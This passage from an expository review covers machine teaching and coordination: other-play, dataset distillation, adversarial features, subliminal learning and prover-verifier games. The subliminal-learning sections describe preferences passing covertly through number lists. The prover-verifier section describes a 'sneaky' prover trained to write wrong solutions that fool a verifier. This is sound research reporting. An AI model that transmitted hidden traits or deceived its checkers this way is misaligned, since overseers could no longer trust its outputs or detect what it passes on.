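Michel and colleagues tested this with 20 agents in a ring, where each agent trained only with itself and its two neighbours. When agents from different parts of the ring were paired, they identified 5% of photographs correctly without partitioning and 96% with it. For objects made of abstract attributes, partitioning raised the figure from 8% to 40%. In fully connected populations, it also restored the effect of population size on structure, so that structure was about 0.1 higher with 20 agents than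 with five. Letting listeners learn from other speakers even a tenth of the time reduced structure.

Recent work confirms that populations can share a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, groups of three agents nearly always learned to interpret signals as the sender intended, and recovered when a fourth agent joined. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports success rates of 99.0%, 97.4% and 95.9% for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The score for shared conventions was between 91% and 92% at every size.

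But a code that a thousand agents share may still be private to the group. Researchers have to test agents from separate populations to find out whether outsiders can follow it.

### Sketches that strangers understand but people don't

Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, ran such a test with networks that communicate by drawing lines. A sender sketches a picture, and a receiver uses the sketch to choose among ten pictures. The right answer is a different picture of the same kind of thing, so the sender can't just convey the details of its own picture. Kim trained 16 separate populations of each size, then paired senders from one population with receivers from another.

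With handwritten digits, strangers succeeded 23% of the time when each population had one agent and 90% when it had 256. With small photographs, success rose from 16% with one agent to 46% with 64. Guessing would give 10%, while networks reached about 95% on digits and 60% on photographs within their own populations. Success with strangers improved much more slowly when many senders shared one receiver, or many receivers shared one sender, so variety was needed on both sides.

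Sketches from larger populations also resembled the pictures more closely. Kim's explanation is that agents with many partners can't rely on any one partner's quirks, so they use visible features of the pictures instead. Separate populations see the same features and so have a shared basis for converging, which arbitrary symbols don't provide.

Sketches can resemble what they stand for, so they are closer to teaching examples than symbols are. This makes the study some of the best evidence that having many partners pushes teaching towards natural signals. But Kim notes that even the largest populations' sketches "remain highly abstract to the human eye", and the study did not test people. The networks all had the same design, so they may have converged on features that are easy for such networks to detect but hard for people to recognise.

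### The lever game

Training with many partners is different from having to succeed with a complete stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a game. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they win only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers earns a reward of 1.0, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9.

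Players who train together will settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, since the other lever pays only 0.9, but which of the nine they choose is arbitrary. Two strangers who have each settled on a random 1.0 lever match one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they always get 0.9. Strangers therefore do much better with the 0.9 lever, which they can both pick out because it is the only one with a different payoff.

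A larger population doesn't solve this problem, because all its members might agree on lever 3 while the members of another population agree on lever 8. Hu and colleagues point out that training in a population would necessarily fail in this game.

Their alternative, *other-play*, trains each player with a partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random. The relabelling may only make changes that leave the game the same, such as swapping one 1.0 lever for another. If J is the payoff, π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies and φ is a random relabelling, training maximises

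the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ.

If a player favours lever 3, the partner's favourite could now be any of the nine 1.0 levers. The 0.9 lever can't change places with any other, so both players learn to choose it.

The same reasoning applies to a teacher with ten pictures for ten concepts. If both networks treat the pictures as interchangeable signals, relabelling removes every private code but doesn't provide a good one to replace it. The networks can distinguish the natural code from the others only if they can already detect that a picture of a dog is more closely related to "dog" than a picture of a giraffe is.

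Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour and number. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used colour swaps as the relabelling.

| Training | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
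|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With the extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One standard agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another interpreted the same hint as "play your second card". Other-play removes conventions that depend on a particular colour, but it can't remove one that treats all colours alike. One agent still used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

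Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading agent trained in the ordinary way. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the ordinarily trained one. This is some of the only direct evidence from people in this line of work, and it suggests that training agents for unfamiliar partners can also help when those partners are people. However, these team scores don't measure how well people understood the hints.

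Later work found limits to other-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. Players who match in the first round can succeed in the second if both repeat their choice or if both switch. Other-play allows either strategy, but a player who repeats will fail with one who switches. Most people would probably repeat, but the relabelling does not favour repeating over switching.

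Other-play also requires knowing which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and finding them is computationally hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided this by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar approach without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners, including an agent designed to play like a person. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn suitable transformations, including some that go beyond relabelling.

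### Language models as strangers

Language models might do better with strangers because they have learned from human text what tends to stand out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) tested them in a set of simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal.

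Nobody has told the players what the light means. If strangers interpret it at random, they average 0 points, but removing the wall guarantees 5. Yet pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice reasoned that "on" usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 as Bob said the "natural convention" was that "on" means "dog". More capable models did not reliably do better. The small model Qwen3-14B chose the safe option, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

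Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play a version of the lever game in which one lever paid slightly more (1.01) and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if every model had chosen it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Because the models knew what people notice, they had a second way to coordinate, and they did not agree on which to use.

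In another game, hints and answers had meaningful relationships that people exploit, for example by assuming that a new hint refers to something not yet named. Models that directly chose their moves scored as well as human players and used the same strategies, but models that wrote programs in advance used arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order.

A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led pairs to remove the wall consistently in the animal game. But it also made models too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played. Human teaching probably depends on some arbitrary conventions. For example, people seem to benefit from reading a necklace from left to right, and a teacher who avoided every arbitrary convention would lose that benefit.

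## Effective training data that people cannot read

Best-response training, which fixes the student before the teacher learns, may not be enough to make teaching readable with every kind of example. The teachers in Milli and colleagues' 2017 tasks could only place points on a plane, choose the lengths of lines or pick from existing pictures. A teacher that can set every pixel of a picture has many more ways to influence a student, and people can't follow most of them.

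### What a teacher can change

The object-property task has 36 different objects, so two picks make 1,296 possible lessons. Each picture is 25 by 25 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 1,875 numbers. If the teacher could set each of these to any of 256 levels, the number of possible pictures would have more than 4,500 digits, and hardly any of the pictures would look like a coloured shape.

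Training a student on coloured shapes covers almost none of the possible pictures, unlike training on points all over the plane, which covers almost any point a teacher could choose. The student's responses to all other pictures are by-products of its training. A teacher can search these responses for useful ones, much as the speaker with a vocabulary of 51,000 searched the responses of its fixed listener.

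The teacher could also change a picture so slightly that it still looks normal. In a hypothetical case, a student scores an example by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding the results. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and vary independently, each typically differing from its average by 0.25. The teacher moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score.

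| Example | Numbers in it | Rise in score | Typical variation in score | Rise relative to variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a plane | 2 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Picture of 25 by 25 pixels | 1,875 | 18.75 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1,505 | 97 | 15.5 |

The rise is proportional to the number of values the teacher can change, while the ordinary variation grows only with the square root of that number. The figures are only illustrative, because real pixels don't vary independently, but they show how changes too small for a person to notice can have a larger effect than everything visible in a photograph.

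### Distilling a dataset into a few images

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, gave a teacher this freedom. They asked how few images could replace a large training set if the images did not have to be real. Their teacher is a calculation and not a network, and their student learns by changing its own adjustable numbers as it studies the images. The method nests one round of gradient descent inside another:

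1. Start with a student whose adjustable numbers are θ₀ and a few images x̃ made of random pixels.
2. Let the student take one step of gradient descent on these images, θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀), where ℓ is its error on the images and η is the step size.
3. Measure the error of the updated student, θ₁, on real images.
4. Work out how a small change to each pixel would have affected that error, adjust the pixels and the step size accordingly, and return to step 2.

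The student's starting point and way of learning stay fixed, so this is not joint training. Yet the resulting images often look like random noise. Wang and colleagues explain that the images encode the student's particular starting point as well as the real data.

A student with one adjustable number shows what this means. It predicts y = wx, and the correct slope w is 2. After studying an example (x, t), it moves from w₀ to

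w₁ = w₀ − ηx(w₀x − t) = (1 − ηx²)w₀ + ηxt.

With a step size of 0.5, the false example (1, 4) moves a student with a starting slope of 0 exactly to the correct slope of 2, but it moves a student that starts at 1 to 2.5. An example works from every starting slope w₀ only if w₀ drops out of the formula, which requires ηx² = 1. The new slope is then t/x, which equals 2 only if the example lies on the correct line. With a step size of 1, for instance, the correct example (1, 2) moves every student to 2.

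Wang and colleagues prove that training a student of this linear type with D adjustable numbers from any starting values requires a set of at least D examples. Networks have far too many adjustable numbers for that, so the team looked for images that work well on average over random starting values. The table compares sets of 100 images, ten per category.

| Training images | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on small photographs |
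|---|---|---|
| Distilled for one known start | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Distilled for random starts | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Random real images | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| The full training set | About 99% | About 80% |

Students learned less from the images made for random starts, but these images were easier to recognise, apparently because they were made without knowing the student's starting point. One of them, for example, shows features of a ship. Within a series, the images the student studied first tended to look noisier, and later ones looked more like real data. The researchers judged the images themselves and did not test them on people.

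### Students that have already learned from natural images

Most of these students started from random values, whereas best-response training starts with a student that has learned from natural data. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) comes closer to the 2017 setup. Its students are four image networks (CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3) already trained on large image collections. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier that sorts the network's outputs into categories.

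Their method adjusts one synthetic image per category until training on it would change a randomly chosen classifier in nearly the same direction as training on the real images. In a test with 1,000 categories, a classifier built on DINO-v2 and trained on these images reached 75.0% accuracy. It reached 50.3% with one random photograph per category, 69.5% with the photograph closest to each category's average, and 83.0% with all 1.3 million photographs. In DINO-v2's feature space, the synthetic images were atypical, tending to lie at the edge of their category or outside it.

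The researchers had to restrict the images to get good results. They built each image in layers, starting with a single pixel and then adding finer detail. They also corrected for colour biases and made sure each image still worked after being flipped, cropped or overlaid with noise. The table shows average accuracy with 100 categories when they dropped one restriction at a time.

| Restrictions on the images | With the network used to design them | With the other three networks |
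|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| No colour correction | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| No layers | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| No flipping, cropping or noise | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Without the layers, the images filled with fine-grained patterns and lost their coherence. Performance fell by only 1.5 percentage points with the network that the images suited, but by 10.7 points with the others. The student had learned from natural images and stayed fixed, yet a teacher that could set each pixel separately produced images that were hard for people to read. This is further evidence that training the student separately on natural data isn't enough to make the images readable. With all the restrictions in place, the researchers found the images remarkably realistic.

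More recently, *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (2026) reports better accuracy and speed, again with one image per category. Many methods still transfer poorly to other network designs, which *DIVER* (2026) calls a critical limitation.

In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) question how much the synthetic images contribute. They point out that many studies also give the student *soft labels*, in which a fully trained network assigns a probability to every category. They compared results with and without soft labels, using 1,000 categories and 100 images per category.

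| Training images | Category names only | Many soft labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 40.9% | 62.9% |
| Real images of well-chosen difficulty | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Patches of real images (RDED) | 44.4% | 58.6% |
| Synthetic images (SRe2L) | 14.9% | 61.4% |

With soft labels, the choice of images makes little difference, probably because the student learns mostly from the labels. When the labels are only class names, these synthetic images teach much less than randomly chosen photographs. Of five large-scale methods, only RDED reliably beat randomly chosen images, and it assembles its images from real ones. Being able to set every pixel therefore lets a teacher make effective images that people cannot read, but it doesn't always improve the teaching. It seems to help most when the lesson is very short and the teacher has detailed access to the student.

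### Patterns in natural data that people overlook

Some unreadable images exploit the quirks of a single network. Others may use patterns that occur in natural images but that people don't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that such patterns explain why tiny changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it.

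They define a *feature* as any rule f that turns an image x into a number. For two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is clearly above zero, so it helps predict the label. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even when someone slightly changes every image in the way that lowers it most. A dog's ears are probably a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs could be useful but not robust.

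Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They tested whether features that people don't notice are enough to learn from:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and choose a different category, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an existing network classifies the photograph as a cat. People still see a dog.
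3. Label the photograph "cat".
4. Train a new network on many such photographs, then test it on ordinary ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong category for all dogs, and so on | 43.7% | 64.4% |

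CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, the visible content is misleading, because a network that learned to call every visible dog a cat would get every ordinary dog wrong. The new network must have learned a good deal from the faint changes.

This closely resembles the giraffe that means "dog", except that the two networks weren't trained together. The network that guided the changes had learned from ordinary photographs, and the new network never adapted to it or influenced it. The code also isn't private to one pair of networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on images they had altered to suit one network. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by changes aimed at that network, which suggests that these designs and that network use similar features. Researchers pair a teacher with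 an unfamiliar network to detect private codes, but this test could miss a code that many networks share and people don't.

Some of these changes don't use patterns from natural data. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed alterations from which other networks could not learn a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls cases like these "adversarial bugs", blind spots that come from one network's particular weights. The unreadable patterns may still be related to what people see. Isolated examples look like noise, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with meaningful patterns and may be more interpretable than they appear.

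*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may overlook the patterns because their eyesight is less acute or because they can't take in details spread across a whole image. In either case, training a student on natural images doesn't ensure that it interprets them as a person would. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that researchers have to build human priors into training explicitly. One way is to train a network to withstand small changes to images. When they made a training set that contained mainly the features such a network uses, ordinary training on it also produced a fairly robust network. A robust student might keep a teacher from relying on changes people can't see, though Ilyas and colleagues did not test this.

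### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

A teacher need not even try to convey a trait for a student to pick it up. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a language model acquires another model's preference from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a language model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
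3. They train a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction.
4. They ask the copy for its favourite animal, and it names the owl more often than before.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation. Because the teacher and student began as the same model, learning from the teacher's outputs moves the student, under suitable conditions, in a direction that partly matches the teacher's own change.

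The mathematics is short in a simplified case. Suppose that training the teacher to love owls changed its adjustable numbers by a small amount d. Let J describe how the model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in its adjustable numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap between the two changes is

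d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly towards it whenever that change affects the lists at all.

For example, suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, both starting at 0. The number lists it writes depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends only on b. Training raises the teacher's b to 1, so its a + b is also 1. The student is trained only on the teacher's lists, and it matches them by raising a and b equally, to 0.5 each. This gives it half the teacher's preference for owls, although the lists never mention owls. In a model with a different starting point, b might have nothing to do with owls, and training on the same lists could leave its preferences unchanged.

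The argument gives the direction of the overall change but not its size, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular preference will carry over. It also doesn't prove that a shared start is necessary, though Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starts, which suggested that it might be.

### Testing whether a shared start is necessary

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models whose random starting values and training data they could vary separately. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on the teachers' number lists. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on lists from unbiased models. The table also gives the median gain among successful runs, in percentage points.

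| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: successful runs | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: successful runs | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting values only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Order of the training data (Pythia) or the data themselves (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but being the same model makes a large difference. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither a start nor a model, 5,010 runs succeeded, far more than chance would explain, but 81% of runs did not. The typical gain among successful runs was only 0.8 points, though a few gains were much larger, up to 61 points. The percentages also depend on which training settings the team tried, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that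 damaged the student's general language ability.

Even the pairs in the last row had much in common. The Pythia pairs had the same design and were trained on the same texts in a different order. 18% of runs succeeded when the models differed in size, and 14% succeeded when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model.

Tang and colleagues then tested what in the lists passed on the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists and made new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the prompts. Students of the same Pythia model still gained 40% to 92% as much as they did from the teacher's own lists. OLMo students gained only 5% to 36% as much, so more of the effect must have depended on how the numbers followed one another. Earlier studies of larger models had found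 that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

People could detect part of the signal by counting these numbers, but they would have no reason to connect a slightly higher frequency of certain numbers with owls.

### How precise is the message?

The numbers often convey something broader than the teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared how much a student's probability rose for each of 30 related answers, such as 30 colours. When the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, the student's probability of answering green could rise more than its probability of answering emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite.

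The student may also learn the topic without learning the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

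In 53 of 56 students, training on number lists even moved the internal representations of unrelated photographs slightly towards the teacher's topic. A deliberate teacher would want to be more precise. The lists work as training data, but they often teach a particular preference poorly.

### Is it an artifact of one training method?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on how researchers train the student. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way to adjust a large model with relatively little computation. It keeps the model's original weights fixed and adds an adjustment with a limited *rank*, the number of independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they adjusted the whole model.

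Later results contradict this. In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, but used the best step size for each rank. The effect fell steadily as the rank rose. When students were trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, and a fully adjusted student did so 3% of the time. The earlier peak at middle ranks had come from using step sizes that did not suit every rank.

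The preference can also transfer without LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that adjusting all of the student's weights can transfer it, given far more lists, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a fully adjusted Pythia model. Feng and colleagues also strengthened the effect at high ranks by penalising large changes to the student. The training method strongly affects how much of the preference a student picks up, but the numbers carry it whichever method the researchers use.

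Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions. A student with many ways to change can fit the lists one by one, while a restricted student may have to shift many number probabilities at once through a single broad change, such as leaning towards cats. If so, there is reason for caution about using limited memory to explain readable teaching. Restrictions that make memorising harder helped Rita and colleagues' listeners learn more orderly codes, but here similar restrictions make students learn more from a signal that people can't read.

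Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the effect can depend heavily on context, still stands. They trained one student on number lists under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student later named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same instruction, but in only 13.0% without it, not far above the original 8.9%.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Feng and colleagues and Amjith and colleagues describe three other proposals:

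- Zur and colleagues think that some words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely.
- Schrodi and colleagues trace the effect to rare points in a list where teachers with different preferences would continue differently.
- Blank and colleagues think that the instruction to love owls acts much like adding a fixed direction to the model's internal signals, and that the student learns a similar direction.

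These proposals may be compatible. In all three, the link between owls and numbers lies inside the model, and a copy of the model has it from the start.

### Similarity in place of joint training

Similar networks can interpret examples in a common way before teaching starts, without having been trained together. In the number experiments, a student can respond to the teacher's lists because it already has many of the same accidental associations. Two networks trained on similar photographs may also share faint patterns that neither learned from the other.

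Cazenavette and colleagues found that images designed to train one network generally worked better for another the more similar the two networks were. They measured similarity as the share of an image's closest neighbours on which two networks agree. Of the four networks tested, DINO-v2 and EVA-02 were the most similar pair, at 0.39, and CLIP and MoCo-v3 were the least similar, at 0.18. EVA-02 reached 65.4% accuracy with images designed for DINO-v2, close to the 70.3% it reached with images designed for EVA-02 itself. MoCo-v3 reached only 39.5% with images designed for CLIP, compared with 63.2% with its own.

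Tang and colleagues found that similarity between teacher and student isn't all that matters, because some models are good teachers but poor students. In a second type of experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to larger ones but picked up little from them. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed on more than a teacher from the student's own model did. These students received much more direct information than number lists contain, because the probabilities covered the names of animals. When the researchers left those names out, the smallest Pythia model passed almost nothing to the next size up.

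Training the student separately therefore prevents the two networks from developing a code together, but it doesn't remove the associations they already share. The teachers in the 2017 tasks could make little use of these associations, because they could not alter the pictures and a single point cannot contain a faint pattern. A direct test would repeat the object-property task with a teacher that can set all 1,875 numbers in each picture, then show the pictures to people and to separately trained networks of different designs. If the other networks interpreted the pictures correctly and people didn't, the student's separate training would have produced a code that works for networks in general.

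## What readable teaching shows about a machine agent

Researchers in *interpretability* try to find out what a machine agent knows and how it reaches its decisions. An agent that teaches in a way people can follow may seem to bring them closer to this goal, but three different claims are involved:

- People can read the agent's messages. They can see what its examples or explanations have to do with the subject.
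- People can learn from the agent.
- People understand the agent's inner workings, the calculations that produce its decisions.

Milli and colleagues measured how closely the teacher network's examples resembled human examples and how well human students learned from them. These measures are evidence about how people read and learn from the examples, but not about how the network chooses them.

### A readable teacher with a hidden rule

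In a hypothetical case, a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. 95% of its training photographs show either edible mushrooms on a kitchen table or poisonous ones in a forest, and the network learned to classify by the background alone. To teach people the difference, it shows them two chanterelles on a table and two death caps in a forest. People can understand these examples and learn from them because they compare the mushrooms and ignore the background, since hardly anyone would think that a table makes a mushroom safe.

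| New photograph | What a person says after the lesson | What the network says |
|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle on a table | Edible | Edible |
| Death cap in a forest | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Chanterelle in a forest | Edible | Poisonous |
| Death cap on a table | Poisonous | Edible |

A person who assumes that the network relies on the mushroom will correctly predict 95% of its answers to ordinary photographs. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, the same person will predict only 50%, no better than guessing. The lesson worked because people supplied their own sensible rule, which the network doesn't use.

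Someone who saw all four kinds could work out that the background determines the network's answer, and could then predict it every time. But they still wouldn't know how the network recognises a table, or how it would classify a mushroom on a fallen log. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, similarly says that an explanation based only on behaviour doesn't explain a model's mechanisms, but can be valuable if it helps people predict what the model will do in new cases.

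### Solutions written for a weaker reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a language model's solutions to mathematics problems easier to check. They call this ease of checking *legibility* and distinguish it from an account of how the model reasoned. A solution can be easy to check even if the model found the answer another way.

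A model from the GPT-4 family first trained on grade-school problems, with a reward only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. As in joint training, the reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the result.

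Their remedy adds a small model, the *verifier*, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the *prover*, receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that convince it. Training runs in rounds:

1. Train a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the initial prover and those of earlier rounds.
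2. Train the prover in both roles against this verifier.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The verifier scores how convincing each solution is, and the researchers compare that score with the average for the same problem and role. When a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover receives a reward of +0.8 for a correct solution and −0.8 for an incorrect one, while the sneaky prover receives the reverse. Any solution that scores below average receives −1, even a correct one from the helpful prover.

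Ideally, the helpful prover would always be correct and convincing, and the verifier would reject every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as they can. They prove that this version is stable exactly when both conditions hold, though real networks only approximate this ideal.

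The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. One early solution to a problem about a lemonade stall includes speculation about whether the seller's relatives put pressure on him. In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The solution's only error is in the division, where it gives 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons and $100 each.

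To test legibility on people, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 paid judges, again with a limit of 45 seconds. Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they checked these about as well as they checked solutions from the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover solved more problems than the initial model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

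The prover probably stayed readable partly because it started out readable and a small penalty discouraged it from straying far from that starting point. But the model trained only for correctness had the same penalty and still became unreadable, so the verifier seems to have helped too.

The evidence on how well people detect the sneaky prover's mistakes is weaker. Human accuracy on these solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgements.

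The verifier also had to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover. When it had used only a ten-thousandth as much, the prover became weak and its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were often correct but still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures.

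They also think the legibility tax may be lower than they measured, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it to a reader. One model could work out the answer by any method, and a second could turn that working into a readable proof. This might preserve accuracy, but the readable text would be weaker evidence of how the first model found the answer.

### Examples that make a classifier predictable

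A different approach is to choose examples that teach people what the machine itself will do. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, adapted Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching for this purpose. The thing to teach is now the machine's own answer, whether or not it is correct. For a target image d, the machine's answer y and a set of examples X,

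P(show X) ∝ the probability that a model student answers y for d after seeing X.

The machine in their experiment was an image classifier, and the model student was the same network with a different final stage. In one case, the classifier labels a picture of a barn as "flagpole". The explanation shows two training images of barns and two of flagpoles, chosen to lead the model student to the same mistake. It also includes *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of each image that most influenced the classifier.

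People then predicted which of two labels the classifier had given to new images. The table compares 66 people who saw full explanations with 76 who saw none.

| Classifier's answer | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All images in the test | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. The explanations made them more willing to expect a mistake, so they predicted the classifier's answers better when it was wrong but worse when it was right.

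The overall gain depends on the test, which contained twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the classifier were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, explanations would lower people's overall accuracy from about 80% to 75%. Explanations would raise it only if the classifier were wrong more than about 36% of the time. A user who mainly wants to catch mistakes might still prefer explanations.

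Yang and colleagues also found that, compared with random examples, chosen ones helped people predict the classifier's answer when it was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. The improvement in spotting mistakes came from the saliency maps. Similarly, with the mushroom network, people would probably learn more from a map that highlighted the table than from two well-chosen chanterelles.

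People may also fail to use what they know about a machine. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) applied Bayesian teaching to the diagnosis of collapsed lungs. Participants could reliably predict the AI's diagnoses, even after the analysis controlled for their own diagnoses. But when they decided whether to certify the AI, they relied mainly on whether they agreed with it.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

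Schut and colleagues began their chess study with the internal signals of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. When AlphaZero analyzes a position, it explores many continuations and selects one. The researchers looked for simple patterns in its internal signals that were stronger throughout the selected continuation than in inferior ones. They represented each pattern as a list of weights, mostly zeros, and treated it as a candidate concept.

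Most candidates were of no use for teaching, so the researchers first tried them on a student network:

1. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and divided them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of such positions.
3. They trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set.
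4. They measured how often student and teacher agreed on the test set, and compared the result with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

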